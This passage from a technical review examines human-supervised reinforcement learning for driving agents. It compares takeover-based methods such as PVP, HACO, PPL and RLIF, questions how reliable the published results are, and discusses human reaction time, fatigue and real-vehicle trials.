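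Cai and colleagues also added random noise to the predicted states. In driving, PPL still beat the other methods when the noise vector was a quarter as long as the state vector. In the ring task, it stayed ahead only when the noise vector was at most an eighth as long. PPL can therefore tolerate inaccurate predictions, but the errors in this test were random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. A model that always assumes stationary traffic makes the same kind of error every time, and the agent could learn that error.

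Cai and colleagues' two methods, PPL and AIM, reached about the same success rate with similar stand-in experts, so the human time they need can be roughly compared. PPL reached 0.80 after 6,000 watched steps, of which the expert drove 1,200. AIM reached 0.82 with 2,000 watched steps and 1,900 expert-driven ones. AIM therefore needed 4,000 fewer watched steps, a difference of 6 minutes 40 seconds, or about 1.4 seconds for each of its roughly 290 requests. If a person needs longer than that to get back into the driving task, PPL takes less of their attention. With PPL, the car also has a supervisor throughout.

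### Automating the timing of takeovers

Several methods from 2026 let a program decide both when to take over and when to hand back control. *UniIntervene++* does this for a real robot arm, using a learned scheduler that chooses at each decision point between the agent, a controller that steers the arm towards a successful recorded movement, and a hand-written program for the task. The scheduler receives the task reward, with a penalty for using the controller or the program. At intervals, it must let the agent work alone for a while. If the agent makes enough progress, the next such period can be longer, and if it strays too far, the period becomes shorter. Without these periods, frequent use of a reliable controller or program could hide how much the agent has improved.

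Across five tasks, people controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for a method in which an operator made the corrections. The trained agents succeeded in 90% of tests, compared with 84%. But the automated helpers controlled the arm for another 55% of the steps, so the agent needed about as much help as with the other method, and an engineer's work replaced much of the operator's. When the researchers removed the hand-written program on two of the tasks, success fell to zero.

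The periods of unassisted work would be easy to adapt to driving, at least in a simulator, and would show when the agent no longer needs help in a particular kind of place. The helpers would be harder to adapt. A simple program could brake or return the car to its lane, but one that could rescue the car in any traffic would already be a good driver, leaving less reason to train another.

The signal for a takeover may not transfer to driving either. An earlier version, UniIntervene, took over when the estimated chance of success had been falling for some time. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants behaved similarly, reacting more to a lack of progress than to single bad actions. This signal would suit a car stuck behind an obstacle. But a car heading for a collision often makes good progress until just before impact, so a driving agent also needs a signal that predicts danger.

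The closest method for driving is *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Its agent predicts a danger signal, called "fear" in the paper, and an expert policy takes over when the signal exceeds an adaptive threshold. The agent gives the expert's action extra influence only if its own value function rates that action above the one it would have taken. This could protect it from poor corrections, whereas PVP and PPL always treat a correction as better than the agent's action. But an agent with a wrong value function may ignore a good correction.

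*TimelyDAgger* (2026), a method for robots, adjusts its threshold after each completed takeover according to how useful the timing was for collecting data. It treats useful timing as a separate goal from detecting failures or reducing the supervisor's workload. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) says all of these goals are hard to meet together because a late takeover may not prevent a dangerous contact, while an overcautious trigger gives the agent little chance to discover its limits.

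In a simulator, an engineer can set the threshold for later takeovers and accept some crashes to get more informative data. On a road, the engineer would have to set it for early takeovers, and a person would still need to watch for dangers the program misses.

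## How far the published comparisons can be trusted

Several papers test HACO, PVP and the cloning methods IWR and HG-DAgger in MetaDrive, and the same method can do well in one paper and fail in another. The table shows test success rates. "Network" means a trained network acted as the supervisor, and a dash means the study reports no result.

| Study and supervisor | Environment steps | HACO | PVP | IWR | HG-DAgger |
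|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, wheel | 30,000 (HACO), 50,000 (others) | 0.83 ± 0.04 | – | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Peng and colleagues, wheel | 40,000 | 0.36 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues, gamepad | 40,000 | 0.00 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Peng and colleagues, keyboard | 40,000 to 51,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| *From Learning to Mastery*, wheel | 50,000 | – | – | 0.70 | 0.30 |
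| Cai and colleagues (PPL), gamepad | 10,000 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | – |
| Cai and colleagues (PPL), network | 10,000 | 0.36 ± 0.15 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.11 | – |
| Cai and colleagues (AIM), network | 2,000 | – | 0.62 ± 0.06 | – | 0.61 ± 0.07 |

PVP beats HACO in every study that tested both. HACO clearly beats IWR, a form of weighted cloning, only in the paper that introduced HACO. In the keyboard experiment, IWR reached the destination more than three times as often as HACO, though its supervisor drove nearly twice as much. In the PPL study's human sessions, IWR reached the destination twice as often as HACO with less human driving (5,200 steps compared with 6,300). HACO's advantage over IWR is therefore doubtful.

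### What could explain the differences

The control device explains part of HACO's decline. In a study that tested both devices, HACO had about 2.0 failures per route with the keyboard and 1.0 with the wheel. The original experiment also used a wheel, but HACO had only 0.2 failures per route. Neither the device nor a smaller budget can explain that difference, because the repeat with the wheel was 10,000 steps longer and the person drove for 21,200 steps instead of 8,300.

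Peng and colleagues also ran HACO with different settings from Li and colleagues. They used batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, a learning rate three times as high, and a ranking-term strength of 1 instead of 10. If this last number multiplies the ranking term, as the corresponding one does in EGPO, the hidden bonus for each human-driven step falls from 5 to ½ while the penalty for a takeover stays the same. The agents that the two papers call HACO would then have been trained with very different incentives.

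The choice of supervisor may also affect the results. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* compares supervisors with at least 20 hours of practice in MetaDrive to supervisors with less than one hour. HACO learned more slowly and less predictably than the paper's own method, especially with the beginners. Peng and colleagues appear to have run HACO only once per device, so their results can't separate the supervisor's effect from the effects of the settings or chance.

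HACO may also have scored low in the PPL study because Cai and colleagues applied PPL's timing to all the interactive methods, so supervisors could decide only once a second whether to take control. If they left the agent in control, they could not step in for the next second. Takeovers also lasted at least a second, and HACO had done best with frequent, brief ones.

A smaller budget probably explains most of PVP's decline with the gamepad, from 0.92 after 40,000 steps to 0.46 after 10,000. But it can't explain why PVP did slightly better with 2,000 steps in the AIM study than with 10,000 in the PPL study. Cai and colleagues apparently trained that PVP agent by cloning, so its 0.62 may reflect PVP's pattern of takeovers combined with HG-DAgger's learning method. That would also explain why PVP and HG-DAgger scored almost the same there.

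IWR's published scores are more consistent. Two research groups that used a steering wheel and 50,000 steps obtained 0.64 and 0.70. The lower scores of 0.23 and 0.33 come from sessions a fifth as long, apparently without the 30,000 recorded steps that IWR started with in other experiments.

HG-DAgger's results are the hardest to reconcile. It succeeded in 4% of tests after 50,000 steps with a person supervising, and in 61% after 2,000 steps with a network supervising. Networks are easier to clone than people, as the behaviour cloning results also suggest, but that doesn't explain why *From Learning to Mastery* reports 30% with a person and the same kind of wheel. That experiment used 20 training scenes instead of 50, which should have made success on new roads harder, if anything. Tuning may explain the difference, but the published results don't establish that.

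### Few sessions and selected checkpoints

Human sessions are expensive, so many results with human participants rest on only one to three sessions. Peng and colleagues recruited five college students aged 20 to 30, all with driving licences and video game experience. The five participants in the PPL study fitted the same description. Older drivers or people who had never used a gamepad might train these agents quite differently.

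Some comparisons within a study are still convincing. In the PPL study's human sessions, PPL led PVP by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.05 based on five runs of each. Peng and colleagues randomised the order in which each participant used the methods and devices, so practice should not have favoured PVP systematically.

Another problem is how researchers choose which agent to report. During training they save copies of the agent, called *checkpoints*, and test each one. The PVP and AIM papers report the checkpoint that scores best. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.50 at each of ten checkpoints, and each checkpoint is tested on 50 independent drives. The measured success rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the highest of the ten will average about 0.61.

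Choosing each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test roads raises every method's result, but methods gain more if they have more checkpoints or if their performance swings during training. The gain is too small to explain PVP's lead over HACO, and HACO's score of 0.14 is more striking because it came from its best checkpoint. But the gain could easily produce a lead of 0.05 or 0.10. Choosing the checkpoint on a third set of roads, used for neither training nor testing, would remove the bias.

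### Baselines carried from paper to paper

The PVP paper's results for SAC, PPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO match those in the HACO paper to the last digit, including the spreads. The PVP paper says its baseline results came from HACO's published code, but identical spreads over five random seeds suggest that the original runs were reused. The CPO result also appears in the 2021 EGPO paper, so one set of CPO runs has served as a baseline in three papers.

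Reusing results saves computing time and is reasonable if the task stays the same, but the papers describe the task differently. Li and colleagues give 20 points for arriving and Peng and colleagues give 10, yet SAC's return is 386.77 in both tables. The PVP paper also gives the crash penalty as 1 point in one place and assigns it a coefficient of 5 in another. A difference of 10 points hardly affects a return near 387, but a fivefold change in the crash penalty could change how an agent drives.

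Readers who see the same weak baseline result in three papers may mistake it for three independent confirmations. *From Learning to Mastery* and *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, both from a group at Tianjin University, also share their IWR and HG-DAgger results, so together they add only one independent test of each method. Errors are repeated too. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* reproduces HACO's safety bound, including the unjustified ε².

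### Different help and different finishing lines

Comparisons with constrained reinforcement learning have a more basic problem, because the methods receive different help. Constrained methods learn from a reward and a crash cost. Takeover methods instead learn from a person, who can recognise danger before a crash and show the agent what to do. Peng and colleagues also told their participants how the simulator calculates success and route completion, so the supervisors knew what the test would measure even though the agent never saw a reward.

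The limit set by Li and colleagues also allowed each constrained method roughly 2,000 crashes in a million steps, and SAC-Lagrangian came close to that with 1,840 in training. A limit of 0.1 crashes per drive might have reduced the number of crashes, or might have prevented the agent from learning to drive, but the HACO paper lists only one setting.

Step counts can mislead too, because they measure how long researchers trained the agent, not how long it took to become good enough. SAC-Lagrangian trained for a million steps, 33 times HACO's 30,000, but in the EGPO study it needed only about 200,000 to reach 0.65. For someone satisfied with 0.65, the ratio would be nearer 7, or somewhat higher if HACO passed 0.65 before its session ended.

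Comparing how many steps each method needs to reach the same return is more informative. With the gamepad, PVP reached a return of 350 in 37,000 steps. TD3 had not reached 350 after 300,000 steps, and its average return was still only 318 after a million. By this measure, PVP learned at least 27 times as fast as TD3. SAC did better than TD3, with a return of 387 after a million steps, so PVP's speed-up over the best available baseline could be much smaller.

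### What a stand-in expert costs

Each stand-in expert in the AIM and PPL studies was trained for 20 million steps, equivalent to 23 days of nonstop driving. AIM's own training took 7,700 steps, about 1/2,600 of its expert's total. The comparison leaves out the expert's crashes as well as its training steps. If the expert crashed throughout training at the rate of the finished EGPO expert, about 2.6 times per thousand steps, it would have crashed about 52,000 times.

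Including the steps used to train its expert, AIM needed 20 million steps to reach a success rate of 0.82, while the expert already had a rate of 0.84. Unassisted SAC reached 0.82 in one million steps. The AIM experiment is useful for comparing ways of using an existing expert, since the training needed to produce that expert doesn't matter for that comparison. It does not show whether takeovers are a more efficient way to obtain a driver than reinforcement learning.

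Cai and colleagues use networks in place of people because human trials take time and vary a great deal. But anyone choosing such a method would need to know about that variation. The trials would also take little time, since five 12-minute sessions with each of the seven interactive methods in their human experiment would total seven hours.

### Independent tests and published code

Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou co-wrote the papers on EGPO, HACO, PVP, AIM and PPL, and helped build MetaDrive. All three of HACO's inventors co-wrote the study in which it scored 0.14, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure. But researchers naturally spend more effort tuning a new method than an old one, and in each of these papers the new method ranks first among those that learn from takeovers.

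There are few independent tests. The Tianjin group's result supports the original figure for IWR. Huang, Sheng and colleagues report 0.83 for HACO with a wheel, which would be an important confirmation if it came from a new experiment. That is hard to know, because the figure equals the original score and papers in this field reuse each other's baseline results.

The instructions for DecisionForce's published *HACO* code link to the human driving that Li and colleagues recorded, so anyone can repeat the behaviour cloning baseline without recruiting a driver. The user changes one setting in the conservative Q-learning program so that its initial cloning phase lasts a million iterations. The paper lists 200,000 for behaviour cloning, so following the instructions may not produce the same clone. The code also depends on software versions from around 2020, and the takeover baselines need a separate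 installation.

metadriverse lists commands for training PVP but none for HACO, IWR or HG-DAgger, the comparisons most in need of checking. The command labelled as the full CARLA experiment starts the MetaDrive program. In *From Learning to Mastery*, the text labels a rejected action −1, but the update formula below it pulls the action's value towards +1. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* prints the formula with the correct sign. A careful programmer would notice mistakes like these, but they make it harder to tell whether a failed attempt to reproduce a result counts against the method.

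### Why the crash totals are harder to dismiss

Defenders of takeover methods can reply that the differences in training crashes are too large for any of these problems to explain.

| Training run | Environment steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP, wheel | 40,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| HACO, original experiment | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 |
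| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 |
| SAC, Tianjin group | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 |
| PPO, Tianjin group | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45 |

The totals differ by factors of 13 to several thousand. SAC-Lagrangian's total had a standard deviation of 490 between runs, so chance can't explain the gap between it and totals of 130 or 30. Results vary more between laboratories than between runs, but still not enough to account for these differences. The Tianjin group's SAC and PPO agents crashed two to three times as often as Li and colleagues' agents, though the Tianjin group used a different set of training scenes.

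The last column shows that PVP with a keyboard crashed as often per step as TD3 and SAC-Lagrangian. Its total is lower because training was 25 times shorter, so the advantage depends on 40,000 steps being enough to train a usable driver. The evidence for that is much stronger for PVP, which reached a success rate of at least 0.81 with all three devices, than for HACO, where a session with 130 crashes ended with a success rate of only 0.14. Even if only one PVP session in ten succeeded, ten sessions would cause about 770 crashes, fewer than half of TD3's total.

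### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give every takeover method the same amount of human attention, such as one hour. That hour would include time spent watching the agent, recording any driving used to start it, and, for robot-gated methods, responding to requests. Constrained methods would have no supervisor but could use as many simulator steps as they needed, and would be tested at several crash limits. The results would show how many steps and crashes an hour of attention saves.

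Each supervisor would train an agent with every method, in random order and without knowing which method was running. In the PPL study, success rates varied between human sessions with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for PPL and PVP. At that level of variation, a comparison with three sessions per method would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.25, and detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 12 sessions per method. Four methods would then need 48 hours of supervision. The total would be lower if supervisors differ in consistent ways, because each person's results could be compared across methods.

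All methods, including behaviour cloning and HG-DAgger, should get the same number of tuning attempts. Stand-in experts would suit this work, since a person can't sit through a hundred sessions. Researchers should fix the settings after a short trial with each control device and before the first participant starts, because HACO's failure with the gamepad shows that a method's performance can depend on how people move the controls.

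Finally, the results should include full learning curves that plot test success against watched time, human-driven steps, environment steps and training crashes. A reader could then choose a success rate and see what each method needed to reach it. The same experiment could help both a team with a fast simulator and no spare staff and a team with one car and a patient driver, though they might choose different methods.

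## Human delay, fatigue and error

Most of the methods so far assume that the supervisor takes over at the right moment and then drives well. Real supervisors react late, lose concentration and sometimes choose a worse action than the agent's. These faults introduce different errors into the training data, and a method that handles one may not handle another.

### Blaming the wrong action

Suppose the agent steers left towards a row of cones at step 100, and the supervisor takes 0.7 seconds to notice and turn the wheel. At ten steps a second, the supervisor's first action comes at step 107. A method that penalises the last action before the takeover penalises the one at step 106. If the agent has been steering back to the right since step 104, the method penalises a correction and leaves the mistake at step 100 unlabelled. HACO's cosine cost penalises the correction only slightly, but it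 doesn't identify the mistake either.

A value update can carry the penalty back to earlier actions. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −1 at step 106 gives the action at step 100 a value of −0.94, but the harmless action at step 99 gets nearly the same value, −0.93. Training can separate the two only if the agent tries other actions at step 100 and no takeover follows. Even then the data are noisy, because the state at step 104 describes the car and the road but not whether the person has already decided to take over. The same steering correction therefore sometimes leads to a penalty and sometimes doesn't.

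Another remedy is to move the penalty back by the person's usual reaction time. COACH, an earlier method that learns from people's feedback, models this delay explicitly, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP does not. Reaction times vary, so a fixed shift doesn't work well.

### How late people react

*Autonomous Vehicles* analyses how quickly test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took control after an alert. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 people were in a partly automated car when it reached its limits in a bend.

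| Situation | Reaction time | Steps at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google test drivers after an alert | 0.83 s (standard deviation 0.53 s) | 8 |
| Mercedes-Benz test drivers after an alert | 0.84 s (standard deviation 0.90 s) | 8 |
| Average across published takeover cases | 2.72 s | 27 |
| Simulator drivers in a bend | 1.18 to 1.74 s | 12 to 17 |

A method that shifted every penalty back by eight steps would often miss by five or more, because the standard deviation of the Google drivers' reaction times alone is five steps. Liang and colleagues also found that reaction times are skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than average. Mean times in the cases they summarise range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

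The test drivers' figures are probably too low for human-gated training, because they exclude the time it takes to perceive a problem. A supervisor watching a learning agent gets no alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for this situation, where the driver must detect the error before responding. In the bend, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. Part of their delay was the time they took to put their hands on the wheel, and a supervisor already holding it would avoid that part. PPL's display of the next second of driving should also help, but a supervisor who needs 0.83 seconds to respond has less than two steps to spare.

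For robot-gated training, the average of 2.72 seconds is the better guide, since the driver may have been doing something else. At 36 km/h the car covers 27 metres in that time. Asking earlier helps, but Liang and colleagues report that takeovers get worse again when the warning comes much too early, and that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

### Attention over a session

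People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time. According to earlier research summarised in *Underload on the Road*, performance declines mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are infrequent. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that drivers in this state are prone to drowsiness and distraction and are likely to start doing something other than monitoring.

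Supervising an agent becomes more like such a task as the agent improves. Even PPL's 12-minute session covers most of the period in which performance usually declines, and PVP's hour runs well past it. Suppose that the agent makes 60 serious mistakes in the first ten minutes and the supervisor misses 5% of them, or three. In the last ten minutes it makes six, and the supervisor misses a third, or two. The supervisor misses fewer mistakes at the end, but a larger share of what the agent still has to learn goes uncorrected. These uncorrected mistakes matter most, because the agent will still make them when it drives alone.

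The 15-minute figure comes from general vigilance research, so it is only a rough guide to supervising a car that may swerve at any moment. The PVP study collected participants' reports of stress but didn't track their reaction times, so it can't show whether their attention declined.

### Agents that tire their supervisors

Peng and colleagues asked their five participants to rate each method from 1 to 5 on compliance, performance and stress. Compliance meant that the agent did what the person intended, and performance meant that it learned quickly and drove well. A higher stress score meant *less* stress.

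| Score (maximum 5) | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Performance | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Stress (5 = most relaxed) | 3.2 ± 0.9 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.9 | 4.7 ± 0.6 |

HACO was the most stressful to supervise, even though participants thought it performed better than HG-DAgger. PVP and IWR were about equally relaxing, so PVP's clearest advantage is how well the agent seemed to learn. The questionnaire listed swerving and unexpected behaviour as possible causes of tiredness, which may have made participants more likely to report them.

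Peng and colleagues attribute much of the stress to swerving by agents with random policies. When they rebuilt PVP on SAC, which uses such a policy, its success rate in CARLA fell from 0.73 to 0.20, and the person had to drive 12,300 of the 24,000 steps instead of 6,600. But switching from TD3 to SAC changed the learning algorithm as well as the steering, and the result comes from a single run. Removing the randomness from HACO also lowered its success rate, from 0.40 to 0.20.

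The swerving has a purpose in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent that always does the same thing in the same state can't find out whether something else works better. But a supervisor can't tell a deliberate experiment from a mistake. If the person corrects it, the agent doesn't learn where the experiment would have led, and PVP labels the action −1. PVP avoids this conflict by dropping the random variation, so the agent meets new situations mainly through its own errors and the person's driving. This makes supervision easier but gives the agent less chance of discovering anything the person wouldn't do.

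### Learning only from when people step in

When a supervisor brakes hard just before a collision, the braking is a poor example to imitate, because a good driver would have avoided the situation. The takeover is still a useful sign that the car was heading into danger. *RLIF* uses that sign, without assuming that the person drives well, by giving a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to all others.

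Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who drives by one policy and judges by another, usually better one. The supervisor is likely to take over when their own action would be worth at least δ more than the agent's, according to the judging policy's value function. If V is the expected return, the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most

$$\min\bigl\{V^* - V^{\text{judge}},\; V^* - V^{\text{drive}}\bigr\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

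where ε is the share of steps at which the agent's action differs from those of the supervisor's policies. Suppose the best policy earns 100 points, and the supervisor drives at a level of 60 but judges at a level of 90. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 10 + 5 = 15 points. The corresponding bound for DAgger, which copies the driving, is 40 + 5 = 45.

The bound is much weaker for steering. Two drivers almost never turn the wheel by exactly the same amount, so ε is close to 1, and the last term grows from 5 to 50. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the takeover reward and that the supervisor reacts to the current action without delay.

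The experiments support the basic idea more convincingly. On a simulated two-legged walker, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor that scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is the reference for a good policy. The RLIF agent reached 103 and the HG-DAgger agent 12. When takeovers came at random, RLIF reached only 19, so the timing of takeovers provided nearly all the useful information. Human timing can also be good enough, at least in slower tasks. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in every test.

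### Letting the agent disagree with its teacher

EGPO's guardian takes over whenever the agent does something unusual, which keeps an agent behind a slow car if its teacher would stay there. In teacher-student shared control (TS2C), Xue and colleagues replace this test with one based on value. The teacher takes over only if

$$V^{t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_n}\bigl[Q^{t}(s,a)\bigr] > \varepsilon$$

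where both values assume that the teacher drives from the next step onwards. Suppose following the slow car is worth 60 points and starting to pull out is worth 59.5, because the teacher could still drop back. With ε = 1, the agent may pull out. If it steers into the other car instead, an action worth 20, the teacher takes over. TS2C estimates the values with several networks, and the teacher also takes over when they disagree too much.

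The rule only permits the agent to overtake. The agent learns that overtaking is worthwhile from the reward the simulator gives it after it passes the slow car.

Xue and colleagues prove that the shared driving earns at least

$$J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where J(π_t) is the teacher's return and β is the takeover rate, weighted by how much the two policies differ. With β = 0.2, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the shared driving could still fall 80 points short of the teacher's, because many small losses that the rule tolerates can add up. A second bound limits crashes, but it loosens as the agent improves. If the method counts a crash as a loss of ten points, an agent that helps the shared driving earn 50 points more than the teacher can also cause five more crashes without breaking the bound.

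In MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues used networks from three stages of PPO training as teachers. With each teacher, TS2C's agent converged to about the same level within 200,000 steps, above the weaker teachers. EGPO's agents stayed close to the level of the two weaker teachers, and their training was more dangerous. To use TS2C with a human teacher, researchers would first need to estimate the value of the person's driving. Xue and colleagues did this for the networks by recording drives with random noise added to the teacher's actions. Adding noise to a person's steering would be unpleasant for the driver, and dangerous on a real road.

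### Asking people to judge

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan assume that people judge driving more reliably than they drive. Their method, AGSA, trains a second agent to decide when to call a person for help. At each call, the person says whether help was needed, drives for four steps, and says whether this stretch was better or worse than their previous one. AGSA learns a reward from the comparisons and combines it with the yes-or-no answers to estimate the value of calling and of not calling. The second agent calls whenever calling has the higher value.

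The driving agent gets the same reward as in RLIF, but its training data leave out everything between the takeover and the moment the person hands back the car. Clumsy driving by the person therefore can't teach the agent bad habits, although the agent also learns nothing from skilful driving.

If ε_r is the largest error in the learned reward, the finished agent's return is at most 4ε_r/(1 − γ)² below the person's. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 40,000ε_r. For it to guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points, the learned reward would have to be accurate to within 0.00025 for every state and action, which a few thousand human judgements can't ensure.

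The researchers deliberately made supervision difficult in the MetaDrive experiment. The participants were students with little or no experience with the simulator, and the researchers added random control delays and changes of speed. Each method had 20,000 steps and three runs. The "failure detection" method learns to call for help by imitating people's takeover decisions. Lower scores for concentration and anxiety are better.

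| Method | Steps involving the person | Training safety cost | Test success rate | Concentration required (1–5) | Anxiety (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 0.19 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

AGSA's agent reached its destination twice as often as the others and took less than half as much of the supervisor's time as PVP or RLIF. It still drove dangerously, with a safety cost of 5.8 per test drive. Supervising seems to have been easier mostly because people were called only when needed, since failure detection was almost as easy on them even though its agent never reached its destination. PVP's success rate was 0.86 with practised supervisors and a keyboard, but that session was twice as long and had no added delays, so we can't tell from the comparison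 how much inexperience matters.

The count of 7,900 steps may also understate the effort. At four steps each, it amounts to about 2,000 takeovers. Each would last 0.4 seconds, half the time that alerted test drivers needed just to respond. If every takeover took two judgements, people would have made about 4,000 in a session of at most 30 minutes. Unless many takeovers ran together, that leaves less than half a second per judgement on average.

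### Keeping the reward and weighting the advice

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, kept the reward and let the agent give less weight to poor advice. Their agent uses TD3 and controls only the steering. It copies the person's action only when its value function rates that action above the agent's own, and it copies more strongly when the gap is larger. The weight on human advice also shrinks as training continues.

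The study had 40 participants aged 21 to 34, far more than the other driving experiments with people. Ten of them trained agents with this method and with two simpler ways of using human guidance, without knowing which they were using. The new method earned the highest average reward during training. The same ten then compared two ways of supervising over 500 short drives: watching every drive, or watching 30 of every 100 with the screens off for the rest. Part-time supervision cut the share of steps they drove from 25% to 15%, and they found it less tiring. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in the agents' rewards, although in the drives without human help the difference was close to significant (p = 0.064) and favoured full-time supervision.

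Part-time supervision also eases the conflict over exploration, because the agent can try random actions when nobody is watching. In a simulator, the resulting crashes harm nobody, but a real car would need a supervisor for those drives as well.

Wu and colleagues conclude that supervisors need no particular skill, but their evidence for this is weak. Training reward averaged −0.21 (standard deviation 0.14) with ten practised participants and −0.48 (standard deviation 0.17) with ten newcomers. Wu and colleagues report p = 0.11 and treat the groups as equivalent. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.001. The comparison between people with and without a driving licence had only five in each group, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

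In five new traffic scenarios, the agent completed every test drive. Ordinary TD3 and a version of DAgger each completed 84.6%, and the two simpler guidance methods completed 76.9% and 65.3%. These percentages are all consistent with a total of 26 drives, which would put the agent four drives ahead of TD3. Surprisingly, the two simpler guidance methods did worse than TD3 alone, even though they used both a reward and a human supervisor. Wu and colleagues suspect that poor human actions disrupted training.

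### Whether outgrowing a supervisor takes a reward

An agent can learn to drive better than its supervisor only if its training can favour actions the supervisor wouldn't take. A reward can do this, and it allowed TS2C's agents to overtake when their teacher would have stayed behind the car ahead. Behaviour cloning trains the agent only to copy the supervisor, and PVP gives the person's action its highest label.

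RLIF's walker, an apparent counterexample, far outperformed its supervisor without receiving any reward. However, the simulated supervisor timed its takeovers with a value function, which gives the agent indirect information about the reward, as Xue, An and Yan point out. A person could provide similar information by judging when to take over, just as a coach can improve a runner who is already faster. MetaDrive experiments with people have not yet shown an agent outperforming its supervisor this way. When the supervisor used a keyboard, PVP's agent arrived in 86% of tests, compared with 97% for the human driving that Peng and colleagues recorded.

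A reward isn't enough by itself either. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP didn't raise its success rate, and two of Wu and colleagues' three guided methods did worse than an agent that had only the reward.

Whether an agent outperforms a person also depends on the reward. SAC, trained on MetaDrive's reward alone, did better than the person only at collecting points for progress and speed, earning an average return of 387 compared with 348. It reached its destination less often (82% of drives compared with 97%) and crashed almost twice as much.

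## Real vehicles and other uses of limited human driving

Nearly all the driving results come from simulators, where a late takeover damages nothing. On a real car, the supervisor has to prevent every crash, and each step takes a tenth of a second no matter how fast the computer is. A few teams have trained agents on real cars. Others keep the learning in a simulator and use human driving more sparingly, either to correct an agent that can already drive or to keep one that learns on its own driving much as people do.

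### Learning to follow a lane in 15 minutes

In an early experiment on learning from takeovers in a real vehicle, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018, *Learning to Drive in a Day*) taught a small electric car to follow a 250-metre private road. The agent received an image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and it chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The undiscounted return was therefore the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in.

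The learning algorithm was DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. One version learned directly from the images. The other first trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, and learned from those numbers.

| Driver | Training episodes | Training time | Training distance | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
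| Agent with raw images | 35 | 37 min | 299 m | 1 |
| Agent with compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 196 m | 0 |

The better agent drove only 196 metres in training, less than the length of the road, so it had to generalise to at least 54 metres it had not driven. Driving 196 metres takes only 71 seconds even at 10 km/h, so much of the quarter of an hour went on computation, at about 25 seconds per episode, and on putting the car back in its lane.

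The task was also very easy. A car that never turned the wheel needed a takeover only every 23 metres. The figures are consistent with a test of one pass along the road. Kendall and colleagues had tuned their settings in a simulator, and they reported each agent's best result. If another driver wanted to use the road, they stopped the episode and restored the agent to its earlier state.

They also recognized why the reward would not scale. As the agent improves, takeovers become rare and it has less to learn from. Because the reward includes no destination, an agent could avoid difficult turns altogether. The agent also ignores what the driver does after taking over, whereas RLIF's agents could later learn from it. PVP's labels also use that information, and a team at Tianjin University used them on the road.

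### Nearly three hours on campus roads

*From Learning to Mastery* presents the Tianjin method, H-DSAC. It keeps PVP's labels of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's, but its value function predicts a mean Q and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. Training moves Q towards a label y with a strength of (y − Q)/σ², and σ settles at roughly the typical gap between the labels and Q.

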